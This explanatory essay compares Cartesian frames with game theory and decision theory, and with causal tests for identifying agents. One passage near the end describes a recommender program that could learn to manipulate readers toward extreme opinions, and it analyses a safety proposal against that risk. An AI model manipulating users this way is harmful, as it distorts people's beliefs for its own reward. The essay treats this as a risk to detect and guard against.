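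This limit matters for frames because Garrabrant treats frames that differ only in duplicates as interchangeable. But it applies only if we require an exact match without knowing which rows were merged. If a tree's table only has to match after merging, the original three-move tree qualifies.

Merging can also change a prediction. In *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, Battigalli discusses a theory by Lin and Palfrey that gives different results for a table and its reduced version. Such theories usually start from a naive player who chooses at random. In the three-move game, this player stops at once half the time if all four original strategies are equally likely, but a third of the time if the three rows left after merging are equally likely.

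Schipper's main result concerns a different gap, where a player may not know that some action exists and may discover it only if an opponent mentions it. An information set then has to include what the player is aware of as well as what she has seen, and Schipper shows that this depends on the tree. A frame would have the same difficulty because its list of options is fixed.

### What groups of players can force

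Game theorists have their own version of ensurable sets. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions in 1982. For each coalition, meaning any group of players, an effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that the coalition can guarantee by some joint strategy, whatever everyone else does. If we take a coalition *K* as the agent of a frame and the other players as its environment, then

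*X* is in the list for *K* if and only if *X* is in Ensure(*C*)

A frame's ensurable sets are therefore the sets that an effectivity function assigns to one coalition. Game theorists also use a weaker notion, in which a coalition has power over *X* if, for each strategy of the others, it has a reply that leads to *X*. The agent who cannot see the weather cannot ensure that her umbrella matches it, but she has this weaker power over a match.

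In 2002, Marc Pauly built coalition logic on these functions. Its basic statement is that a coalition can bring about some fact. For games with finitely many outcomes, he identified the conditions a list must meet to describe what coalitions can force in some game. One condition is that if one coalition can force *X* and another, with no members in common, can force *Y*, together they can force both. Nina can make the left digit 1 and Tom can make the right digit 1, so together they can write 11. This can fail when coalitions overlap. If Jack, Kate and Luke decide on a party by majority vote, Jack and Kate can force a party and Kate and Luke can prevent one, but the three can't do both because Kate can't vote both ways.

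Effectivity functions describe what each coalition can force, but they omit some of the information in a frame. In a game where two people each show heads or tails, and we record only whether the coins match, neither player can ensure a match or a mismatch. Neither can a bystander, so she has the same ensurable sets as a player. But the bystander observes, in Garrabrant's sense, whether the coins match, while a player does not, because the player's own choice affects the result.

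### Can game theory represent agents that overlap?

Garrabrant claims that game theory divides the world into agents and non-agents but that "we can't represent nontrivial agents that intersect other agents". This is too strong as a claim about the whole field, because coalitions can overlap. Jack and Kate form one coalition, Kate and Luke form another, and each pair can decide whether there is a party. His corporation example can be modeled the same way, with employees as the players and each department as a coalition.

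Game theorists have also long divided single players into parts. Harold Kuhn's work on games in tree form allows a player to be a team whose members know different things. In bridge, for example, two partners can count as one player who acts on one hand of cards at one turn and on another hand at the next. *Cooperation in games and epistemic readings of Independence-Friendly sentences* uses teams in a logic game where one opponent chooses objects to make a sentence true and the other to make it false. It gives each opponent one team member for every logical word that calls for a choice, since a member may not know what a teammate chose earlier.

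Selten's agent form goes further and gives every information set its own agent, with the same payoffs as the original player. *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (2013) credits it to both Kuhn and Selten. In the ultimatum game, Ben becomes two agents, one who answers fair offers and one who answers unfair ones. Yosef becomes five agents and Zoe becomes two, and these seven agents match the seven factors that put their digits in the right order.

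Game theory can represent overlapping and nested agents, but only by combining players from a fixed list. Causal games, which combine games with causal diagrams, also assign each decision to an agent in advance. Nina and Tom's game has three nonempty coalitions: Nina alone, Tom alone, and both together. None of these is the agent who chooses whether the two digits match. We could write a new game whose players are "left digit" and "match", but then Tom would no longer be a player or a coalition. In the theory of frames, Nina, Tom and the "match" agent are all multiplicative subagents of the same team, and we can compare them without rewriting the game.

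In frames, the driver who has promised not to take the country road also has the same relation to her earlier self. A game theorist could represent the promise as a move in a tree or as a smaller game, but neither representation treats the later driver as a coalition. Garrabrant's claim is more defensible if it means that game theory has tools for many kinds of overlap, and frames supply one relation that covers those kinds and some others.

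### The absent-minded driver

Where we draw the boundary around a player can also change what looks rational. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the puzzle of the absent-minded driver. A man is planning his drive home along a road with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he continues past both, he has to stay at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

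If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at any intersection. His expected payoff is

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this plan and finds himself at an intersection. He always reaches the first and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the probability that this is the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein let him reconsider *p* for both intersections at once while he keeps this belief. If he is at the first, *p* gives him 4*p* − 3*p*², and if he is at the second, it gives him 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

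0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

The best value is now *p* = 1/3, which gives 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. He wants to abandon the plan although he has learned nothing unexpected. Yet if he used 1/3 on every trip, he would average only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that when he is at one intersection, he can decide only what to do there. They treat his behaviour at the other intersection as given, so he continues there with probability 2/3. The two acts then compare as follows:

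- Exiting now gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing now gives 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. By the same calculation, this is true only when he expects to continue with probability 2/3, because he would prefer to exit if the probability were higher and to continue if it were lower.

The two sides agree about the road, the payoffs and the belief of 0.6. They differ over what belongs to the agent:

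| | the agent chooses | held fixed | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| planning before the trip | the rule for both intersections | nothing about his driving | 2/3 is best |
| Piccione and Rubinstein's driver | the rule for both intersections | his belief about where he is | 1/3 is best |
| Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver | the act at this intersection | his belief and his rule at the other intersection | both acts give 1.6 |

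We can write the third treatment as a frame by giving each intersection its own agent:

| | exits at the second | continues at the second |
|---|---|---|
| exits at the first | 0 | 0 |
| continues at the first | 4 | 1 |

Aumann, Hart and Perry treat the absent-minded driver at each intersection as a separate agent. Each of these agents is a multiplicative subagent of a driver who could tell the intersections apart. If the absent-minded driver does not randomise, he is an additive subagent of that same driver, with only two options, "exit at both" and "continue at both". Selten's agent form divides the driver less finely, because it would not separate two intersections that belong to one information set.

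The boundary between what is inside and outside the agent is also awkward in the second row of the comparison. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver controls his choice at both intersections, but he treats his belief that he is at the first one as fixed, even though it depends on those choices. That belief is 0.6 if he continues with probability 2/3. If he switched to 1/3 at both intersections, it would be 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

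Even when the driver's belief changes with *p*, the best *p* at an intersection differs from the original plan. The expected payoff there is (8*p* − 6*p*²) / (1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. This formula averages over intersections, while the original plan maximizes the average payoff per trip, and the two differ because a higher *p* makes the driver reach more intersections on each trip. We therefore have to decide whether to average over intersections or trips, as well as which turns belong to the agent.

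Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver will reason the same way at both intersections and that he knows this, but they deny that he can control his turn at one intersection while he is at the other. Someone who thinks a robot should choose as though it also controlled an identical robot has reason to disagree, and would again treat both turns as part of the agent.

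## Setting up decision problems

All three treatments of the absent-minded driver use payoffs and probabilities to compare his options. A frame lists options but does not rank them.

Before applying a decision rule, an agent has to make a table of its possible acts, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each combination. *Decision Theory FAQ* uses the example of a homeowner deciding whether to pay $100 to insure a $100,000 house against fire, where the table is easy to make. Garrabrant hoped frames would help in harder cases, such as when someone has predicted the agent's choice, or when the same decision looks different at two levels of detail.

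### Newcomb's problem with two columns or one

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. If it predicted that she would also take an open box containing $1,000, it has left the closed box empty. She knows the rules but can't see into the closed box. Garrabrant and colleagues use this as an example of a decision table, with the contents of the closed box as the columns:

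| | full | empty |
|---|---|---|
| take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. Because her choice cannot change a prediction already made, the theory recommends taking both.

If the predictor is never wrong, however, two of the four cells describe things that cannot happen. For illustration, we can replace the two columns with one:

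| | the predictor is accurate |
|---|---|
| take the closed box | $1,000,000 |
| take both boxes | $1,000 |

Taking one box is now the better choice. In the second table, the agent also controls whether the closed box is full, because it is full in one row and empty in the other. She does not control this in the first table, where each row contains both a world with a full box and a world with an empty one.

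Both tables are parts of a larger one. An environment can be a way of responding to the agent, and there are four ways in which the contents of the box could depend on her choice:

| | full regardless | empty regardless | full only if she takes one box | full only if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

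Neither row dominates here. We get the first table by assuming that one of the first two columns holds, and the second by assuming that the third does. A causal decision theorist deletes the last two columns because the money is either already in the box or not. Someone who thinks that the agent's choice settles what the predictor found when it studied her keeps only the third. The theory of frames permits either deletion, so the dispute about Newcomb's problem becomes a dispute about which columns to delete.

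Even after we add probabilities, the better choice depends on which columns we use. With the columns "full" and "empty", taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the probability of a full box. But suppose we use the larger table and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and we give the third column a probability of 0.99 and the fourth 0.01. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

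Evidential decision theory, which also counts what an act indicates, reaches the same two figures from the original columns by letting the probability of a full box vary with the row. That probability is 99 per cent if she takes one box and 1 per cent if she takes both. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest adding a single probability measure over environments, which cannot vary with the row. An evidential decision theorist who uses it would have to build the connection between the act and the box's contents into the columns.

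### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails and the predictor is asking for the money. The worlds in this table record the coin as well as the money:

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
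| pay if asked | gains $10,000 | loses $100 |
| refuse if asked | gains nothing | loses nothing |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once she knows the coin landed tails, it seems natural to delete the first column. Paying then costs $100 and gains nothing, so she should refuse.

Both sides can accept the table as a description of the situation before the toss. Even a causal decision theorist would commit to paying if she could do so before the prediction. The two sides disagree about whether the agent may delete a column after hearing the result.

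By the definition of observing, the agent does not observe the coin, even though the predictor tells her how it landed. She would need a row for each combination of the two different entries under heads and the two under tails, which makes four rows, but she has only two. In one of the missing rows, the one she would like most, she refuses after tails and still gets $10,000 after heads. She lacks these rows because what she does after tails affects what happens after heads. An agent who sees the weather has all her rows, since what she does in the rain doesn't affect what happens in the sun.

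### Two readings of an observation

The eleventh post of Garrabrant's sequence, "Eight Definitions of Observability", helps explain the disagreement. Its additive definitions split the agent who sees the weather into two agents, each promised one kind of weather. Its multiplicative definitions treat her as a team of two, each of whom knows that their choices make no difference in the other's weather.

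To state this second promise exactly, Garrabrant calls an agent powerless outside a set *S* if, for every environment *e* and all options *a*₀ and *a*₁,

if *a*₀ · *e* is not in *S*, then *a*₀ · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*

The team member who acts in the rain has this table:

| | rain | sun, teammate takes the umbrella | sun, teammate leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the umbrella | *ur* | *us* | *ns* |
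| leaves it | *nr* | *us* | *ns* |

Her table still includes the sunny worlds, but her rows are identical where it is sunny. Her teammate's table is the same with rain and sun exchanged. Combining their choices gives 2 × 2 = 4 options, which are the four rows in the table of the agent who sees the weather.

Garrabrant calls the additive reading updateful and the multiplicative one updateless, as with the two views of time. When she observes rain, an updateful agent discards the sunny worlds, while an updateless agent becomes the part of herself that affects only the rainy ones. He proves that the two definitions are equivalent, so we can use either for a fact the agent can observe.

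The choice of reading does matter in counterfactual mugging. The updateful reading deletes the heads column, so the agent refuses. The updateless reading requires a part of the agent that acts after tails and is powerless after heads. No such part exists, because whoever answers the predictor's request also determines what happens after heads. The agent therefore still faces both columns, and the calculation that gives $4,950 applies.

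Garrabrant prefers the updateless reading because it copes better with facts that an agent can only approximately observe. It makes sense to speak of a part of her that has a very small effect on the other worlds. For illustration, suppose that after heads the predictor consults its prediction only with probability *q*, and otherwise gives her nothing. A policy of paying is then worth

0.5 × *q* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000*q* − $50

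This is positive only if *q* is above 1 per cent. The updateful agent refuses whatever *q* is, and below 1 per cent the updateless agent refuses too, so she can safely act as though she had observed the coin.

This does not show that she ought to pay. She might reply that the heads worlds did not happen, so she has no reason to spend real money on them. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski tries to answer her by redefining a decision problem. He defines a decision-point as an agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts at one moment. A decision procedure is a rule for choosing at any decision-point, and a decision problem takes a whole procedure and returns a world and a utility. We could write such a problem as a frame with decision procedures as the rows and probabilities on the columns. Procedures that pay in counterfactual mugging do better on average.

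Demski disagrees with philosophers who would say that updateful and updateless theories simply answer different questions, one about acts and the other about policies. He thinks that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should not put those decisions in conflict.

He also admits a drawback. To calculate the $4,950, the agent needs the probabilities she had before the toss, whereas an updateful theory needs only her present state of mind. He also allows for a person who refuses. If she cares only about the world she is actually in, then how the coin landed is part of what she values, and her decisions before and after the toss may not fully serve the same purpose. Demski says he has not completely worked this part out.

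### When a problem does not fit an agent

Demski's definition also lets us ask whether a given agent could face a given problem. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. A causal decision theorist smokes. If everyone else reasons as she does, they all smoke too, and smoking no longer indicates a lesion. If they don't, the statistics about them may not apply to her. Either way, she cannot consistently accept the problem as described. A frame would not reveal this inconsistency, because it comes from the probabilities.

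In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes and finds the large one empty. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking the small box. Updateless decision theory recommends leaving it, because the predictor fills the large box for agents who would leave the small one even then. An agent who follows this advice never sees the large box empty. In a table with a single column for an accurate predictor, the row "leave the small box if the large one is empty" contains a world where the large box is full.

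Demski considers Transparent Newcomb well defined because we can work out what happens to any procedure in it, and considers Smoking Lesion defective because we can't. One of his readers had the opposite intuition, and argued that if the predictor is perfect and honest, taking both boxes should not be one of the agent's options. The theory of frames does not settle which options to include as rows either.

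### Agent simulates predictor

Extra computing power can make an agent do worse in Newcomb's problem. In a version called agent simulates predictor, the agent can simulate the predictor and work out what it predicted before she chooses. Taking both boxes gives her an extra $1,000 whether the closed box is full or empty, so she takes both whatever she finds. The predictor is too weak to simulate her in full, but it can work out that she will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty and she gets $1,000. An agent who could not simulate the predictor, and who took one box, might have left with $1,000,000.

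In a comment under *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant describes it from the agent's side. She receives a proof that she will take a certain action, and then she has to choose. By choosing, she helps determine whether she receives that proof in the first place. For illustration, suppose the predictor hands her a correct proof of what she will do and fills the box accordingly. If more than one proof would be correct, it uses the first one it looks for:

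| | looks for a one-box proof first | looks for a two-box proof first |
|---|---|---|
| always take one box | one-box proof, $1,000,000 | one-box proof, $1,000,000 |
| always take both | two-box proof, $1,000 | two-box proof, $1,000 |
| do what the proof concludes | one-box proof, $1,000,000 | two-box proof, $1,000 |
| do the opposite | no correct proof exists | no correct proof exists |

The last row is a problem because the agent would make any proof she received false. A frame must have a world in every cell, so the modeller must either delete this row or add worlds in which no proof appears. Even without the last row, the agent does not observe which proof she receives. An observable fact is either true in every world of a column or false in every world of it, but each column here contains a world with a one-box proof and a world with a two-box proof.

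Garrabrant suggests that the full proof is not a "true input", because it must compress her deliberation to be short enough for her to understand. Some of its details therefore depend on the very reasoning that she is supposed to base on it. He wants to say that, although the proof comes first by the clock, her decision about how to respond to it comes earlier in logical time, an order based on a generalised notion of causality. In this order, she settles the row, and the proof is part of the resulting world.

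In a footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant added that a high-level description of a computation might be earlier in logical time than its exact details. The predictor could then know that she takes one box but not know every step of her reasoning. Garrabrant did not turn either idea into a definition.

He wondered whether learning something over time and observing it in a coarser description might be fundamentally the same. A reader replied with a proof sketch that counts against the simplest version of this idea. In the example of the AI that detects primes, primality becomes observable once we stop recording temperature. Externalising part of the AI's choice cannot produce an equivalent table, because externalising keeps the same worlds in the table, while ignoring temperature changes them.

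### Uncertainty about logic

Before she sees a proof, the agent in the last problem is uncertain about the output of her own computation. Frames have difficulty with uncertainty about computations even in simpler cases. Suppose someone can pay $5 for a ticket that pays $20 if 1,003 is prime. She has not tried to factor 1,003 and thinks the chance that it is prime is one half, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $20 − $5 = $5 and buys the ticket.

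But 17 × 59 = 1,003, so there is no possible world in which 1,003 is prime. A table of possible worlds therefore has only one column, in which she loses $5, and it cannot show why buying the ticket was a reasonable gamble. The prime detector example did not have this problem because its columns stood for different numbers the detector might receive.

Her observations do not reflect her ignorance either. The fact that 1,003 is not prime holds in every possible world, so as a set of worlds it is *W*, which every agent observes. The table is therefore the same before and after she does the division.

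We could add a column for the impossible case, but then we would have to decide what else is true in that world. If 17 × 59 is still 1,003, the world is contradictory. If it isn't, multiplication works differently there, and we have to say how much else changes. We could describe the world too coarsely to include such facts, but this stops working as soon as she starts to divide.

Garrabrant calls connecting frames with logical uncertainty a major open problem, and it especially concerns him because frames are so updateless. For logical facts, a table that keeps every world would include worlds that were never possible. If the predictor in counterfactual mugging used a distant digit of π instead of a coin, the $4,950 would depend on such a world. Demski also regards it as an open question which mathematical truths an updateless agent's starting probabilities should already include.

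### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms are a standard foundation for maximising expected utility, but he restricted his theory to small worlds. Ken Binmore explains the idea in *Making decisions in large worlds* with two proverbs that Savage quoted. One can always look before one leaps in a small world, but a large world has bridges that one cannot cross before one comes to them.

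Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with each other. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) says that Savage expected people to achieve this by imagining everything they might learn, noticing where their reactions conflicted, and revising them. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory where nobody could do this. Similarly, a frame whose rows are whole policies requires someone to list in advance everything the agent might observe. In counterfactual mugging, calculating the $4,950 expected value of paying involves assuming that the agent could have considered the predictor's offer before the coin toss.

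Savage also raised the narrower problem of whether the best act in a coarse description stays best in a finer one. For illustration, suppose a traveller can take a ferry or a train. She values arriving on time at 8, arriving on time after a good view at 16, and arriving late at 0. The second row gives the probability of each column:

| | clear, line open | fog, line open | storm, line open | storm, line blocked | average |
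|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| ferry | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| train | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |

The ferry is better. Now suppose we record only whether she is on time. The train is on time in the first three columns and the ferry only in the first two, so the train is at least as good in every column and better in one, whatever positive value we give to being on time.

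Thoma and Weisberg (2017) explain in *Risk writ large* that expected utility theory gives the same result at both levels if the utility of each coarse outcome is the weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it contains. That average is 9.6 / 0.7, or about 13.7, for a punctual ferry trip and 8 for a punctual train trip. The traveller therefore needs two coarse worlds for being on time, one for each kind of transport. To find their values, she has to use the detailed table that the coarse one was meant to replace.

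Other decision rules can give different answers even when we calculate the coarse values by the rule itself. Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory due to Lara Buchak, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square this probability. If she has an equal chance of 0, 1 and 2, the value of the gamble is

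0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Thoma and Weisberg then combine the two worst outcomes into one, worth (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4 by the same rule. The gamble's value falls to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9.

Changing the level of detail can also reverse a ranking. Thoma and Weisberg compare a certain $1 million with a gamble that gives a 1 per cent chance of nothing, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the cautious agent values the certain million at 1 and the gamble at 0.9901. A millionaire's life can still go well or badly, so they then replace each amount with a bell curve of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The certain million is now worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900. The reversal depends on how widely these lives vary. With half that spread, a slightly more cautious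 rule prefers the certain million again.

So whether the best act stays best depends on both the decision rule and how the coarse worlds relate to the detailed ones. Frames supply only the relation between the worlds. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct small worlds rather than find them. He sees an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares someone's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing.

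### Later work on where options come from

Frames do not seem to have become a common tool in decision theory. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends them to any number of agents by giving the table one dimension per agent. It also introduces "manageability", a weaker condition than ensuring, which applies when an agent can make something true with a given degree of certainty, provided the other agents behave in particular ways.

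A frame takes the agent's list of options as given. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, asks how an agent who sees herself as part of nature could identify what she controls. He requires that the agent's model include all her reasoning, including her reasoning about herself, and contain only what she thinks might be the case. He finds that Richard Jeffrey's decision theory comes close to meeting both requirements but does not explain how she identifies her options. He proposes, roughly, that she takes herself to control a matter when her probabilities for its possible outcomes track how desirable she finds them.

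*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), which Herrmann wrote with Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein, applies these requirements to Savage's decision theory. Savage's agent has no probabilities for her own acts, because acts and states of the world belong to separate sets. She must also rank every function from states to consequences, including acts she considers impossible, such as flipping a coin to control whether there is a nuclear attack.

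The first criticism would also apply to a frame with probabilities only on its columns. The worlds can record that the agent takes an umbrella, but she would have no probability for taking it. The second criticism need not apply, because a frame can leave out any row, although the modeller decides which ones, rather than the agent.

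## Testing whether a chosen line picks out an agent

Having a Cartesian frame for something does not show that it is an agent. Rohin Shah warned that we should not expect these frames to reveal agents inside a neural network. To judge whether a line surrounds an agent, we need information that a frame leaves out. Some researchers look for this information by changing the world and watching whether the system adapts. Others look at how much the inside of the system depends statistically on the outside.

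### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not fit, even though it stops the water as well as a plug designed for the job, because the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

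The definition relies on causal models, in which each variable has a rule that sets its value from other variables and from chance. An intervention replaces one of these rules, for example by forcing a switch to stay on. A mechanised causal model also represents each rule as a variable, so we can ask whether changing one rule would change another. Causal models often assume that it would not. For instance, altitude affects air temperature through a physical law that stays the same whatever else we change. Agents break this assumption because their decision rules depend on other rules.

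Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

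If we swap the two probabilities for the cheese, these figures swap too, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. So the rule for placing the cheese affects the mouse's decision rule. The mouse must be able to learn of the change, so Kenton and colleagues suggest changing the placement rule across many trials and measuring what the mouse does once it has finished learning. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a habit, would not test whether it adapts.

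### Running the test on a thermostat

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat in words. To illustrate the full procedure, we can give it four variables:

- *T*: whether the room is below or above 20 degrees
- *D*: whether the thermostat switches the heating unit on or off
- *X*: whether the temperature then rises or falls
- *U*: 1 if the temperature moves towards 20 degrees, and 0 if it moves away

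Normally the temperature rises when the unit is on and falls when it is off. Suppose someone rewires the unit so that the reverse happens. The thermostat has four possible rules, and the table gives the value of *U* for each:

| rule for *D* | normal unit | reversed unit |
|---|---|---|
| on below 20, off above | 1 | 0 |
| off below 20, on above | 0 | 1 |
| always on | 1 below, 0 above | 0 below, 1 above |
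| always off | 0 below, 1 above | 1 below, 0 above |

The procedure has three steps:

1. Take any two variables, including the variables that represent rules. Hold everything else fixed, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds.
2. Examine each arrow from the rule for one variable, *W*, to the rule for another, *V*. The arrow is "terminal" if the rule for *V* still responds when nothing depends on *W* any longer, but stops responding when nothing depends on *V*.
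3. If an arrow is terminal, label *V* a decision and *W* a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

We first apply this test to a thermostat already on the wall. If we reverse the heating unit so that it cools, the thermostat still switches it on below 20 degrees and makes a cold room colder. The thermostat's rule does not respond to changes in any of the other rules, so there are no terminal arrows and the procedure finds no agent.

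Now suppose we include the thermostat's designers. If they had known the unit would be reversed, they would have built a thermostat that follows the second row of the table. The rule for *D* therefore responds to the rule for *X*. This arrow isn't terminal, because if *U* ignored the temperature, the designers would have no reason to prefer one rule to another.

The rule for *D* also responds to the rule for *U*, since the designers would build a different thermostat for a customer who wanted the temperature to move away from 20 degrees. Nothing in the model depends on *U*, so it has no outgoing arrows to cut. The response stops if we make *X* ignore *D*, because the thermostat then can't affect the temperature. The arrow from the rule for *U* to the rule for *D* is therefore terminal, so *D* is a decision and *U* is a utility.

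Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction. By their definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They treat most reinforcement learning programs the same way. A program whose policy no longer changes after training is generally not an agent, although the training process is. So if we test a neural network by intervening only on the finished network, we may find no agent even though a goal shaped its behavior.

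People usually pass the test without relying on their creation process, because we can tell them that the unit now works the other way round. In the comments on *Discovering agents*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, one of the authors calls such systems "proper agents" and contrasts them with systems, such as a spinal reflex, that inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world.

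### Leaving variables out

Even with the creation process included, the labels depend on which variables are in the model. In another of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. Three modellers include different variables:

| variables in the model | decision | utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
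| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Each description is reasonable. The third modeller, for example, finds that the designer chooses a blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller chooses.

All three modellers still find an agent. In the discussion under the post, an author expects this to hold more generally, with a coarser description perhaps changing the labels and the number of agents but not whether there are any. The author had no results on this, and it can't hold for every choice of variables. Suppose we model the thermostat and its designers with only *T* and *D*. A variable can be a decision only if its rule stops responding when we cut the variable's effects. Nothing in this model depends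 on *D*, so cutting its effects changes nothing. *D* therefore cannot be a decision, and the agent disappears. The paper allows for this by requiring the model to include the utility, or a variable on the path to it, for the procedure to identify a decision.

Leaving out the rules can also hide a risk. For example, a program that recommends articles might learn to push readers towards extreme opinions because that makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would bring no benefit. The proposal looks safe in an ordinary causal diagram because the changed opinion has no arrow to the reward.

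But suppose the engineers built the model of the reader from past clicks. If readers had reacted to articles differently, the model would predict different clicks and the program would learn to recommend different articles. Kenton and colleagues argue that the program would then be influencing readers in a goal-directed way. A mechanised model shows this dependence, which runs through the rules. It also shows that the proposal may be safe if the engineers get the predictions another way.

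### What the experiment requires

The paper proves that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. Two of the strongest are that agents respond optimally to every change and that an experimenter can give each variable any deterministic rule. The thermostat model has 2 possible fixed values for *T*, 4 rules for *D*, 4 for *X* and 16 for *U*, since *U* depends on both *T* and *X*. Even this simple model therefore has 2 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 512 combinations.

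The procedure can also miscount agents when its assumptions fail. If a human and a robot have the same utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. If someone's decision affects only another person's utility, the procedure misses the person who made the decision.

A commenter under the post raised the more basic difficulty that variables in nature are not already sorted into events and the rules behind them. One of the authors replied that repetition can separate the two. If a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines, for example, each choice is an event, and the pattern it settles into is its rule. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objected that people can change their rule in response to a single event. This makes the division hard to apply to someone who learns halfway through a game that the controls are reversed, because her choice and her rule change at the same moment.

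Tom Everitt, another co-author of the paper, sees its main value as clarifying concepts, and doesn't claim to have an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. An experiment that we could run in principle helps us say what we mean by an agent, even if we never run it. Shah's warning about neural networks therefore also applies to this test in practice, although the definition specifies what to look for in a network.

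### Separating the inside from the outside

Markov blankets require no interventions to define. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once we know their values, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Suppose a weather station has a sensor that reads "cold" or "warm" correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a computer that stores the reading correctly 80 per cent of the time. On a cold day, the computer stores "cold" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. On a warm day, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The computer's memory therefore depends on the weather. But if we know that the sensor reads "cold", the computer stores "cold" with probability 0.8 on either kind of day, so the sensor is a blanket between the memory and the weather.

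The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use blankets to describe living things in a theory called the free energy principle. This literature divides a blanket into "sensory" and "active" variables (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020). A person's eyes would be sensory and her muscles active. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, 2019) proposes blankets as a precise criterion for where a mind ends. By this criterion, minds have boundaries nested at several scales, some of which extend into the environment. The blind man's stick could then fall inside the boundary while he walks.

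However, having a Markov blanket is not enough to make something an agent. Every variable in a causal network without loops has one, whether the network describes a puddle or a brain. The blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

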